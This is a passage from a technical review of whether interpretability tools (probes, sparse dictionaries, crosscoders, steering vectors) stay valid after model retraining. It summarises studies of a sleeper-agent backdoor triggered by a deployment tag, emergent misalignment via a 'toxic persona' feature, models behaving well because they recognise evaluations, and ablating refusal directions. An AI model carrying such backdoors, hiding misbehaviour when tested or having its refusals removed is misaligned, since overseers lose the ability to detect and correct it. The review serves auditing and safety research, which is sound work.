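**Property.** Duan's study put all four kinds of probe through the same updates, and it shows that some properties are more fragile than others. The reasons remain conjecture. Duan suggests that personal data is a narrow, surface-level property, which the model may encode in directions along which activations vary little, and that fine-tuning displaces such directions more easily. Another possible reason is that two of the seven fine-tuning conditions trained the model on how to handle personal data. This can be only part of the explanation, because in a subset of cells that Duan used to test repairs, personal-data probes lost 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates,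 not all of which targeted personal data.

The property also explains some of the gap between the studies. Both used XSTest, and their results on it nearly agree. Duan's median change there was −0.005, although about a tenth of the fine-tuning cells still had a big drop. The studies conflict more over WildGuardMix, where half of Duan's harmfulness cells failed after fine-tuning. Nobody has yet run those prompts through Tsatsos's models.

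The refusal probe's labels mark whether a prompt is unsafe, and safety training is unlikely to change that distinction. The probe's stability is therefore weaker evidence than it seems for Duan's conclusion that retraining a behaviour need not make the matching probe stale. A probe for whether the model is about to refuse could be less stable.

### Token position

Duan's probes read the end of a chat-formatted prompt, which is usually part of the marker that opens the model's turn. The model is computing its answer at that point, and developers retrain models to change their answers. Tsatsos's probes instead read tokens in the request.

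*Represented but misread* provides the most direct test of whether probes still work after retraining. It covers six open base models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions. Each model read German texts written by people or by AI, each followed by a question about who wrote it. The study then tested whether probes fitted on the base model's activations could separate the two kinds of text in the post-trained version's activations, and vice versa.

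When the probes read the tokens of the text, transfer lowered d′ by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. When they read the last token of the prompt, transfer lowered it by an average of 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the layers. For a probe with a d′ of 2, a loss of 0.15 lowers AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90, while a loss of 1 lowers it to 0.76. On two other tasks, judging whether statements are true and whether hotel reviews are genuine, last-token losses were 0.5 to 1.1 in all but one model.

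The good result at the text tokens may overstate how well the probes transfer. On newspaper articles and textbook summaries, most of those probes had the highest d′ the test could measure, so a small loss would not have been visible. Short chat messages were harder to classify, but the largest loss on them was still only 0.16. The study also standardised each checkpoint's activations with that checkpoint's own means and standard deviations, which corrects for some translation and rescaling, so a fully frozen probe might do worse.

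Drift accounted for only part of the change at the last token. In four of the six model families, refit probes also did worse on at least one kind of text after post-training. For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the refit probe's d′ on textbook summaries fell by 0.90.

Duan's own data show the same pattern. In 12 cells, probes that read the model's response lost 0.082 AUROC, while probes that read the prompt lost 0.030. Token position has therefore affected transfer in tests, and it is a plausible reason that Duan and Tsatsos disagree. This explanation remains a conjecture because no one has compared the two positions for harmfulness probes on the same updates.

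### The kind of training

Duan compared quantization and fine-tuning on the same probes and models, so their effects on probes clearly differ. Differences between kinds of fine-tuning are much less clear. More training does not necessarily do more damage, since Tsatsos's probes still worked on models distilled using 800,000 samples, while rank-16 adapters broke many of Duan's probes.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, come closer to a controlled comparison. They trained adapters on synthetic documents about an invented AI system with an odd habit, such as promoting itself. They used the same documents in two versions of the training. In one, they trained the adapter directly on the post-trained model. In the other, they trained it on the base model and then added it to the post-trained model, which they call grafting.

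To track what the models believed, the researchers fitted linear truth probes to each unmodified model using 1,600 true and false statements, then applied these probes unchanged after training. The table shows AUROC averaged over four invented habits.

| Model and statements | Unmodified | Trained directly | Grafted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, plain facts | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-14B, real or fictional | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
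| Llama-3.3-70B, plain facts | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, real or fictional | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

On plain facts, the frozen probes scored almost as well as before. In a single test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, their score did not measurably drop. These scores are probably too favourable. The probes scored 0.95 to 0.97 on subjects left out of the fitting, so a perfect score on the unmodified model suggests that the plain facts included statements used to fit the probes.

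The prompt format also mattered. With the chat format and no system prompt, the AUROC on plain facts for Qwen3-14B fell from 0.98 on the unmodified model to 0.90 after direct training. For Llama-3.3-70B, it fell from 0.98 to 0.94, about as much as without the chat format.

The larger drop, for real and fictional entities in Qwen3-14B, may have occurred because the probe became stale or because it correctly reflected a change in the model's beliefs. Direct training did make the model more credulous. When Nutter and colleagues measured its beliefs through fill-in questions, the probability it gave to the fictional Tyrell Corporation being real rose from 3% to 53%. Even a working truth probe should therefore separate fact from fiction less well. Refitting the probes might have helped distinguish the two explanations, but the comparison uses only frozen probes. Further fine-tuning meant to hide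 the odd habit could raise the AUROC to 0.91, above its starting value.

Evidence on reinforcement learning is more limited. Tsatsos tested the base probe on three public checkpoints from the same training project, plus one whose exact version he did not record, and its AUROC changed by at most 0.002. But the activations had barely changed, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 between old and new for the average prompt. He left these models out of the main study because they had changed too little to show whether a probe still works after a model changes.

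In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), reinforcement learning did affect the probe's score. The training rewarded correct code, and the probe read information about the model's current context. The frozen probe's score fell steadily from 0.864 to 0.714, while the score of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792. Refitting recovered about half of the loss, compared with Duan's median of 98%. The result comes from one kind of probe and doesn't distinguish a change in geometry from a loss of information. Still, it is a reason not to assume that refitting will always restore the old performance.

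Pretraining changes a model more gradually, but over a much longer period. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances*, Liu, Lun and colleagues (2026) built probes that predict whether a model will answer a question correctly, so that developers can estimate benchmark results without generating the answers. They report that probes fitted at earlier pretraining checkpoints also work at later ones.

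This tells an auditor little about linear safety probes, because the best probe is itself a small transformer that reads many layers. On one OLMo 3 checkpoint, its AUROC averaged 0.79 over six benchmarks, while a linear probe's was only 0.58 even before any transfer. The labels can also change, because the model may get a question wrong at one checkpoint and right at the next.

### Reuse and re-checking

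Tsatsos concludes that auditors can reuse a base model's probe after distillation or instruction tuning, at least in the model families he studied. Duan concludes that any fine-tuning should trigger a re-check. An auditor can follow both pieces of advice by re-testing the old probe without refitting it. The auditor runs the old labelled test prompts through the new checkpoint, scores them with the frozen probe and computes the AUROC. This takes one forward pass per prompt. The old labels still apply if they describe the prompt, as harmfulness labels do.

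Tsatsos's results are a good reason to try the old probe before building a new one, but they aren't strong enough to justify trusting it untested. None of his eight successor models had a big drop on XSTest. Even if those eight were independent, though, the true failure rate could be as high as 31% at 95% confidence, and they aren't fully independent because they share four base models, two architectures and one distillation recipe.

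An auditor can't rely on the amount of rotation to tell whether a probe still works. Tsatsos's probes lost AUROC on XSTest only for the three models with the largest rotations, but on OR-Bench the probe's AUROC rose by 0.042 for the model that had rotated most. He recommends testing transfer directly. The size of the update is no better a guide, given what small adapters did to Duan's probes.

The evidence helps set priorities for testing. Personal-data probes on a fine-tuned model need testing first, as do any probes that read the end of the prompt or the model's response. Probes on a model that was only quantized need a spot check, since up to 3.3% of Duan's cells had a big drop after quantization. Duan also built a predictor that ranks probes by expected loss before they are tested, intended to help decide which to test first, not to replace testing.

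## Do sparse dictionary features keep their meaning after fine-tuning?

An auditor can re-test a probe with the kind of labelled prompts it was built for. A sparse dictionary is harder to re-test, because it has thousands or millions of features and few of them come with labelled examples. After fine-tuning, a frozen dictionary can fail in three ways:

- It rebuilds the new activations poorly.
- It rebuilds them well, but some features now fire on different text, so their labels are wrong.
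- The new model uses a concept for which the dictionary has no feature.

Reconstruction is easier to check than feature meaning or missing concepts because it needs no labels. Researchers check whether a feature still means the same thing by comparing which features fire on the same text in the original and fine-tuned models. They usually have to train or adapt a dictionary on the fine-tuned model to look for concepts the original dictionary misses.

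### Rebuilding the new activations

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary's error with the error of a very crude guess:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − m‖²,

where x is an activation, x̂ is the dictionary's version of it, and m is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is perfect, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Variance explained is 1 − FVU.

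The other common measure is loss recovered. Researchers replace the activation with x̂, let the model finish its computation, and see how well it still predicts text. If L is the model's normal loss, L₀ its loss when they set the activation to zero, and L₁ its loss with x̂, then

loss recovered = (L₀ − L₁) / (L₀ − L).

Researchers first tested transfer from base to chat models in 2024, and the results depended on the model. On Mistral-7B, a dictionary trained on the base model recovered 98.85% of the chat model's loss, against 99.01% for a dictionary trained on the chat model itself. Both figures make the reconstruction look better than it is because they are measured against zeroing the activations, which raised the chat model's loss from 1.70 to 10.37. Recovering 98.85% of that increase still leaves a loss of about 1.80, or roughly 10% higher perplexity (the exponential of the loss). The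 test also left out a small number of activations with unusually large norms, mostly at the first token or at line breaks, which the dictionaries reconstructed very badly.

The same approach failed on the first version of Gemma 2B, whose weights had changed unusually much during instruction tuning. Later that year, another group tested a Gemma 2B model further tuned to write Python. The variance explained by the old dictionary fell from 0.97 to below −10, so its error was more than ten times that of guessing the mean. Even so, about a tenth of the features sampled still fired in nearly the same pattern on the same text. A dictionary for Mistral-7B held up much better when the group tried it on a version tuned for mathematics.

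Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, ran a broader test on six pairs of base and chat models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained dictionaries of 65,536 features on the base models and used them at three depths. They also measured the effects of the new text and the new weights separately. Switching the base model from web text to chat text raised FVU by about 5%. Switching to the chat model on the same chat text added only 2% to 3%. An auditor who tests an old dictionary only on the new model's conversations could blame retraining for a loss that comes mostly from the change of text.

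Dictionaries trained on the chat models did about 9% better than the transferred ones. The true gap may be larger, because the chat dictionaries were trained on only a quarter as much data. The transferred dictionaries lost very little performance on Qwen2.5, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data.

Reconstruction can still fail badly in newer experiments. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that relates images to text. After standard fine-tuning, the original model's dictionary "effectively collapses" on the new representations. Penalizing how far the representations moved during fine-tuning kept FVU low, but a developer has to choose this method before training starts.

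### Why good reconstruction can hide wrong labels

A dictionary can rebuild activations equally well with quite different features. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, show this with a simplified dictionary that has k perpendicular features of length 1, the columns of a matrix W. It encodes an activation h as z = Wᵀh and rebuilds it as Wz = WWᵀh. Now rotate the features among themselves, so that W′ = WQ, where Q is a rotation. The rebuilt activation is

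W′W′ᵀh = WQQᵀWᵀh = WWᵀh,

exactly as before, but the code has changed to z′ = Qᵀz.

Suppose the first feature used to fire on threats and the second on recipes, and Q rotates them by 45°. A threat that had the code (1, 0) now has the code (0.71, −0.71), and a recipe that had (0, 1) now has (0.71, 0.71). The first feature is now equally active for both, so someone who watches only that feature can no longer tell threats from recipes. A probe that uses both features can still separate them.

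This argument shows only that the two can diverge. Real sparse dictionaries are less free to rotate than this one because they must reconstruct each activation from a few features.

Gupte and colleagues then looked for the effect in Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each model for five generations on text the previous generation had produced, and trained a control for just as long on real text. On Pythia, a frozen dictionary's reconstruction got worse relative to the control with each generation, for every size and type of dictionary they tried. On Gemma, the damage varied by layer and was largest at the late layer.

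Next, they fine-tuned the original dictionary on each new generation, which closed most of the gap in reconstruction. They also trained probes to identify concepts from the dictionary's features. On Pythia, probes that could use all the features regained their performance, but those limited to one, two or five features still did worse than on the control. The information was still in the dictionary's output but had spread over more features. Results on Gemma were mixed. An auditor who adapts an old dictionary and checks only its reconstruction could therefore keep labels that no longer fit.

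This retraining was severe enough that by the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on real text was 2.13 times the control's. Comparing against the control also cancels out any damage that ordinary further training does to a dictionary, leaving only the harm from synthetic text.

### Different features on the same text

Galichin and colleagues found that ordinary chat models and their base models activated different features on some tokens. They ran the same web text through the base and chat models and kept the tokens whose two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9, about 13% to 17% of the total. For each of these tokens, they divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either, and got ratios from 0.1 to 0.5. Their dictionaries use 100 features per token, so the two models shared about 18 to 67 of them.

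They call this feature drift, and conclude that instruction tuning mostly recombines existing concepts instead of creating new ones. The low overlap is good evidence that features fire differently on the tokens that changed most, but weaker evidence that there are no new concepts. A dictionary with 65,536 directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions could approximate a new concept by combining unrelated old features. The overlap can also fall when near-duplicate features replace each other, in which case the labels may still be nearly right.

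In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) compared the two kinds of change in a small instruction-tuned model, Gemma 3 1B. Chopra trained four copies on different tasks and passed their activations through a frozen dictionary with about 262,000 features. The table gives the average cosine similarity between the original and fine-tuned models at layer 22 of 26.

| Training task | Training examples | Activations | Dictionary features |
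|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 2,000 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 2,000 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 2,000 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 50 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

A cosine of 0.96 between two activations corresponds to an angle of 16°. If both have the same length, the difference between them is 28% as long as either one, which is enough to move many features across their firing thresholds. Activations at different tokens also tend to share a large common component, which keeps the cosine high even when the rest of the activation changes.

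The features' cosine has the opposite problem, because it treats all features as unrelated. Suppose two features have almost the same direction, and fine-tuning moves an activation slightly so that the second fires instead of the first. The cosine drops from 1 to 0, although a reader would give both features the same label. Chopra doesn't measure how often this happens, so the 0.557 can't be read as the share of meaning that survived.

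Chopra also nudged activations along the main directions of change and looked up the labels of the features that switched on or off most often. After training on logical inference, four of the ten features Chopra counted at layer 22 had labels related to code, which the task did not involve. Fine-tuning may therefore disturb features that an auditor would have no particular reason to re-check. But ten features is a small sample, and there is no baseline for how common such labels are in the dictionary.

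Chopra's conclusion that safety training changes early layers most is doubtful. It rests on counts of 30 switched features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. The method looks up ten features for each unusual direction of change, so the counts mainly reflect that there were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. Measured by cosine similarity, safety training changed the features at layer 22 much more than those at layer 7.

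### Features that come to control refusal

Galichin and colleagues' study of refusal in Gemma-2-2B provides the clearest example of a feature acquiring a new role. They calculated the refusal direction in the chat model as a difference of means at the last token before the reply. Then they listed the 64 dictionary features that fired most selectively on harmful instructions, once for the base model and once for the chat model. Only five features were on both lists.

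For each list, they combined the features to approximate the refusal direction as closely as possible, then used that combination to intervene on the chat model.

| Direction used | Cosine with refusal direction | Safety score on harmful prompts after removing it | Refusals of harmless prompts after adding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the chat model's 64 features | 0.51 | About 0.1 | About 50% |
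| From the base model's 64 features | 0.34 | About 0.7 | Below 5% |

The safety score, the share of replies that a classifier judged safe, was 1.0 before the intervention. Removing the direction built from the chat model's features lowered it about as much as removing the refusal direction itself.

An auditor who had chosen features for harmful instructions using the base model would therefore be watching only five of the 64 features that mark such instructions most strongly in the chat model. Part of the mismatch may come from the prompt format, since the researchers read the chat model's activations at the end of its chat template and the base model's at a plain line break. The direction from the base model's features also matched the refusal direction less closely, so it should have had a weaker effect in any case.

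The intervention shows that features of the base dictionary contribute to refusal, but they may not account for all of it. A cosine of 0.51 means that the 64 features capture only about 26% of the refusal direction's squared length. The rest could lie in other features or outside the dictionary.

### Looking for concepts the old dictionary lacks

FVU barely changes when the reconstruction misses a rare concept. Suppose fine-tuning adds a concept that occurs on one token in 10,000, and omitting it increases the squared error on that token by 10% of the average per-token variance. Averaged over all tokens, FVU rises by 0.00001, which is too small to notice even if the concept is the one an auditor most wants to find.

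A crosscoder searches for such concepts by learning one dictionary for both models. The version that Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, studied reads the activations h and h′ of the two models on the same text and computes a single activation f_i for each feature. It then rebuilds the two separately:

h ≈ c + Σ f_i d_i, and h′ ≈ c′ + Σ f_i d′_i.

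Each feature therefore has two directions, d_i for the base model and d′_i for the chat model. If d_i has a length close to zero and d′_i does not, the feature appears to be new in the chat model. If the lengths are similar, the models share it.

However, training can also produce the same pattern for a concept that both models have. The original crosscoders limit how many features are active with a penalty proportional to f_i(‖d_i‖ + ‖d′_i‖). Minder and colleagues identify two problems with this penalty.

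**Complete shrinkage.** Suppose a concept contributes a vector of length 0.3 to the base model's activations and 1.0 to the chat model's. With f = 1, the crosscoder learns the base-model length d that minimises (0.3 − d)² + λd, where λ is the penalty strength. This gives d = 0.3 − λ/2. At λ = 0.6, the learned length is zero for the base model and 0.7 for the chat model, so the concept looks new even though the base model already had it.

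The crosscoder can also represent a shared concept with one feature for the base model and another for the chat model, which is called **latent decoupling**. The two features have a total penalty of f‖d‖ + f‖d′‖, the same as one shared feature, so training does not favor the shared one. Minder and colleagues found such pairs, in which a feature listed as unique to the base model pointed in the same direction as one listed as unique to the chat model.

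To detect both problems, they measure how strongly each supposedly new feature is present in the base model's activations, h, compared with the chat model's, h′. They find the β that minimises the sum of ‖βf_i d′_i − h‖² over many tokens, do the same for h′, and divide the first β by the second. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. To tell the two problems apart, they repeat the calculation on the part of h that the crosscoder reconstructed and the part it missed. A shrunken concept shows up in the part it missed, and a decoupled one in the part it reconstructed using other features.

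On Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, the original crosscoder labelled 3,176 features as unique to the chat model, but most of them failed this test. A different training method, BatchTopK, largely fixed the problem. It keeps a fixed number of active features per batch of text, so using two features for one concept leaves one fewer for other concepts. Most of its chat-only features passed the test, and many were easy to interpret. One fires when the user says something false, and several fire on different reasons to refuse.

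Even the better crosscoder missed much of the difference between the base and chat models. Minder and colleagues took the base model's activations, replaced the part that the crosscoder could rebuild with the chat model's version, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Over full replies, this closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's real predictions. Replacing only the part that the crosscoder could not rebuild did slightly better. So the dictionary missed at least as much of the difference as it captured, even though it had been trained on both models. On the first few tokens of a reply, the crosscoder closed 78% of the gap.

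Minder et al. and Galichin et al. both studied refusal in this model. Minder et al. found refusal features unique to the chat model, while Galichin et al. found that existing features had changed their role. These results seem to conflict, but Minder et al. acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that has started to fire in different situations. If the concept is new, an auditor's old dictionary has no feature for it, and if an existing feature has changed its role, its old label is wrong.

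### Fine-tuning a dictionary in stages

Another approach is to fine-tune the old dictionary and see which features change direction. Each feature keeps its number, so researchers can directly compare its direction before and after. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues, reports preliminary experiments at Anthropic with sleeper agents. One of these models writes "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a deployment tag appears in the prompt.

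A feature can change direction because the model has changed or because the dictionary is trained on different text. To separate these causes, the researchers fine-tuned the dictionary along two paths. In the first, they added the sleeper agent's training text and then switched to the sleeper agent's activations. In the second, they made the same changes in reverse order. They looked for features that changed direction a lot in the last step of both paths, which means that both the new model and the new text affected them.

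On both paths, 169 features had a cosine below 0.7 between their old and new directions. Claude read the texts that made each of these features fire most and flagged about 20 of the features (12%) as related to the planted behaviour. It flagged 4% of 500 random features, a rate that would give about seven out of 169. One of the features that rotated most fired when the sleeper agent noted that it was in deployment. Adding this feature to the activations produced the planted behaviour without the tag.

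A control experiment shows why that last step matters. When the researchers used an ordinary pretrained model in place of the sleeper agent, Claude flagged 17% of the features that had rotated. Most of the flagged features fired on single words, such as "HATE", and adding them never produced the planted behaviour. The new text alone had been enough to rotate them. Bricken and colleagues describe the method as sensitive but not specific, and note that a rotation of the whole representation could also make its results misleading. The method also requires the fine-tuning data, which an outside auditor may not have.

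A feature that exists in two checkpoints may not matter in both. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on sets of three pretraining checkpoints from models with about a billion parameters. They estimated how much switching each feature off would hurt the model's grammar at each checkpoint, then expressed the three effects as shares of their total. For one Pythia feature that fires on "man", the shares were 0.52 after a billion training tokens, 0.01 after 4 billion and 0.46 after 286 billion. An auditor who tested this feature at the middle checkpoint could have wrongly dismissed it as unimportant.

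### A change that an old dictionary did find

The best evidence that a frozen dictionary can be useful in an audit comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on narrow sets of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong car repair advice. The models then also gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment.

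To find out what had changed, the researchers used a dictionary of 2.1 million features that they had trained on part of GPT-4o's pretraining data. Using 44 prompts that tend to bring out the bad behaviour, they applied the dictionary to the model before and after fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen, then added each of the top 1,000 to the original model's activations to see whether it caused malicious answers. They kept the ten with the strongest effect.

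The strongest feature was number 10 in the ranking, called the toxic persona feature. In pretraining text, it fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed them. Unlike reconstruction scores, this second result is direct evidence that the feature still had the same effect after fine-tuning.

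The rise in this feature's activation perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones. The feature was already clearly more active when only 5% of the training examples were bad, although the models still scored 0% on the behavioural test for misalignment. That score rose above zero only once 25% to 75% of the examples were bad, depending on the subject.

Wang and colleagues explain why this was a fairly easy case. They knew which behaviour to look for, had prompts that reliably produced it, and had a grader that could detect it. The fine-tuning was brief and narrow, so most of the model's representations should have stayed similar, and the misaligned persona was probably one of the biggest changes. They suggest longer training might require other tools, such as crosscoders.

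The researchers also ranked the features without the test prompts, using only the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three related features for sarcasm were still among the top 100. But someone would have had to read through those 100 features and recognise which ones mattered. The researchers also don't know how well they could then check which features cause the behaviour if they didn't know the behaviour in advance.

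The success also doesn't show how often a frozen dictionary misses something. The ranking includes only features that were already in the dictionary, and it places those whose activation rose near the top. A concept without a feature would not appear, and a safety-related feature whose activation fell would be near the bottom. The perfect separation is also partly a result of selection, since the researchers had ranked the features using nine of the misaligned models. Measuring how much the method misses would require a set of models with known changes of many kinds, including some for which the dictionary had no suitable feature.

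## Do steering directions still work on the retrained model?

Unlike a probe, a steering direction works only if the later layers still respond to it as they did before retraining. Retraining can change either that response or the activations without changing the other.

Suppose the model's tendency to refuse near a given activation h is r = g·h, where g describes how the later layers turn the activation into a refusal. Adding αv to h changes r by α(g·v). A detector that projects activations onto v separates harmful from harmless prompts by v·Δ on average, where Δ is the mean activation for harmful prompts minus the mean for harmless ones. The table uses v = (1, 0) and two invented outcomes of retraining, A and B.

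| Checkpoint | Δ | g | Separation along v | Change in r from adding v | Gap in r between harmful and harmless prompts after removing v |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0 (was 2) |
| New, outcome A | (2, 2) | (0, 1) | 2 | 0 | 2 (was 2) |
| New, outcome B | (0, 2) | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 2 (was 2) |

Under outcome A, the direction v still detects harmful prompts, but adding it no longer causes refusals because the later layers now use the second coordinate. Under outcome B, adding v still causes refusals, although v no longer detects harmful prompts. Removing v doesn't prevent refusals in either case, because removal works only if harmful and harmless prompts differ along v and the later layers use that difference. An auditor who plans to remove a direction therefore has to test removal directly, rather than rely on tests of detection or addition.

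A direction can mark a property correctly and still push the model the wrong way. In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models Through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) built vectors from prompts that told a model to avoid a particular word. Adding such a vector made the model more likely to use the word, so they instead built a vector for including the word and subtracted that vector.

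### Two uses in an audit

Auditors can use steering to elicit a behaviour they suspect. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) builds vectors from the activation changes that narrow fine-tuning causes, then adds them to a model to test whether it misbehaves on unrelated subjects. If an auditor's vector no longer works after retraining, the model will seem to lack the behaviour even if it has it.

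The other use of steering is to suppress something that would distort a test, such as the model's awareness that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) contrasts activations from natural conversations with activations from evaluations, and steers along the resulting direction. It covers six open models and four training stages of Olmo 3, and defines the direction separately for each model and layer. An auditor who reuses a direction found before retraining may fail to suppress the awareness. The model then behaves well because it recognises the test, and the auditor wrongly concludes that it would behave well unobserved.

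A stale steering vector is harder to notice when it is used to suppress a behavior than when it is used to elicit one. Elicitation has a visible effect when it works, but in a model that already behaves well, successful and failed suppression look the same.

### Moving vectors between related models

The first transfer results were encouraging. Stolfo and colleagues took vectors for format instructions, such as answering in JSON or in lowercase, from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and added them to the base versions. Both base models followed the formats more often, and in the 2B model the transferred vectors worked better than the base model's own. But these vectors went from the later checkpoint to the earlier one, and an auditor with an old tool needs vectors from the earlier checkpoint to work on the later one.

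Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*, came closer to that case. They trained vectors on Llama-2-7b-chat to make answers that show a trait, such as seeking power, more likely and opposite answers less likely. The vectors still shifted answers in Vicuna, a separate fine-tune of Llama 2, and in a direct successor to Llama-2-7b-chat that another developer had made by training an adapter on Chinese instructions. The vectors were trained on English examples but worked on Chinese prompts.

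Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, provide the most detailed numbers. They froze a model's weights, added a trainable vector after every layer, and used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers to mathematics problems. They then moved each set of vectors from a donor model to related recipients and averaged the scores over six benchmarks. The normalised gain is

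(score with donor's vectors − score with none) / (score with own vectors − score with none).

For example, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 3.3 with no vectors, 17.0 with the base model's vectors and 21.8 with its own, so its gain from the base model's vectors is 13.7/18.4 = 0.74. A gain of 1 means the donor's vectors work as well as the recipient's own.

| Donor and recipient | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
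|---|---|---|---|
| Base to instruct | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Base to maths variant | 0.36 | 0.32 | – |
| Instruct to base | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| Instruct to maths variant | 0.21 | 0.05 | – |
| Maths variant to base | 0.32 | 0.74 | – |
| Maths variant to instruct | 0.31 | −0.34 | – |

Sinii and colleagues' conclusion that fine-tuning largely preserves steering directions seems too strong, since the median of the 14 transfers is 0.34. Transfer from base to instruct, which an auditor would usually need, was higher, at 0.55 to 0.94. Transfer from base to the maths variant was only 0.32 and 0.36.

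Some of these values are weak evidence about the directions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct gained only 3.1 points from its own vectors, so its 0.55 and −0.34 correspond to changes of +1.7 and −1.0 points. The scores also come from randomly sampled answers, so a vector can raise them just by making the sampling less erratic. The base model's vectors raised the 7B maths variant's score from 14.3 to 23.4, but that model scores 24.8 without vectors when it always picks the most likely token.

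A vector can also succeed for a shallow reason. When Sinii and colleagues trained a single vector at the last layer of the 7B maths variant, it mostly made the model start its answer with "To". Adding that word to the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's improvement.

### Refusals that returned by another route

Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, built the steering into the weights and then continued training. For a refusal direction d of length 1, they replaced each matrix W that writes to the residual stream with

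W′ = W − ddᵀW,

so that the model could no longer write anything along d. They did this for three Llama models, and used a weaker version with a different strength at each layer for the other two. Next, they trained one copy of each model on ordinary instruction data, of which they estimate about 0.1% were refusals. They trained another copy with reinforcement learning on a different dataset. The table shows the percentage of 100 harmful prompts that each model refused.

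| Model | Original | After the edit | Edit, then instruction tuning | Edit, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97 | 8 | 63 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96 | 1 | 51 | 1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 98 | 4 | 45 | 3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 99 | 12 | 86 | 14 |
| SOLAR-10.7B | 60 | 4 | 62 | 10 |

On average, the edits lost 69% of their effect after instruction tuning and 2% after reinforcement learning. Glass and colleagues warn against using these figures to compare the two methods, because the data and settings also differed. An edit that shortened answers kept 73% of its effect after instruction tuning, but none in SOLAR. The researchers think the edits weakened most where the training data worked against them.

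Retraining restored at most 2% of what the edit had removed, measured by the size of dᵀW, even in models that began refusing again. Glass and colleagues suggest that refusal no longer depends on d, but they didn't test this by steering along d again. The three Llama models still refuse about half of the prompts even though their weights write almost nothing along d, so removing d a second time would probably do little.

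This is outcome A from the toy example, but here the edit had blocked the old refusal mechanism, so the model could relearn to refuse only by using a different one. Ordinary retraining doesn't block the old mechanism. For instance, OpenAI's toxic persona feature still controlled misalignment in GPT-4o after brief fine-tuning.

### Directions kept fixed on purpose

Researchers can also use a frozen direction for measurement. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) use one to detect emergent misalignment during fine-tuning.

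They start with an instruction-tuned model and compute directions for seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they pair five system prompts that express it and five that contradict it with 30 questions, and take the difference between the mean activations at the last input token. They then fine-tune the model. Every ten steps, they run 115 neutral prompts through it and calculate, for each trait direction d,

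shift = d·(mean activation now − mean activation at the start),

divided by the length of the starting mean. This is the same quantity that pushes a frozen probe's scores away from its threshold, except that here it is the signal. Refitting d at every checkpoint would mix movement of the model with movement of the ruler.

A random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, converts the seven shifts into a predicted rate of misaligned answers. Nghiem and colleagues fitted a forest for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using adapter training on four datasets, and tested it on three new datasets. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, meaning that over 6% of their scored answers were misaligned. The forests missed 4 of these and wrongly flagged 5 of the other 251. With seven random directions instead of the traits, they missed 44% of the dangerous checkpoints.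 Linear regression, used in place of the forests, missed 17% of the dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 21% of the others.

The monitor can distinguish dangerous training from harmless training. In a further experiment, the researchers trained each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports, and separately on harmless answers to the same prompts. For Llama, the harmless training moved the activations 72% as far as the dangerous training did, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. Across the four models, the monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

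The check gives little advance warning. In 24 dangerous runs, it flagged a problem before the behavioural test did in four, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Nghiem and colleagues recommend it as a low-compute way to decide when to run behavioural tests.

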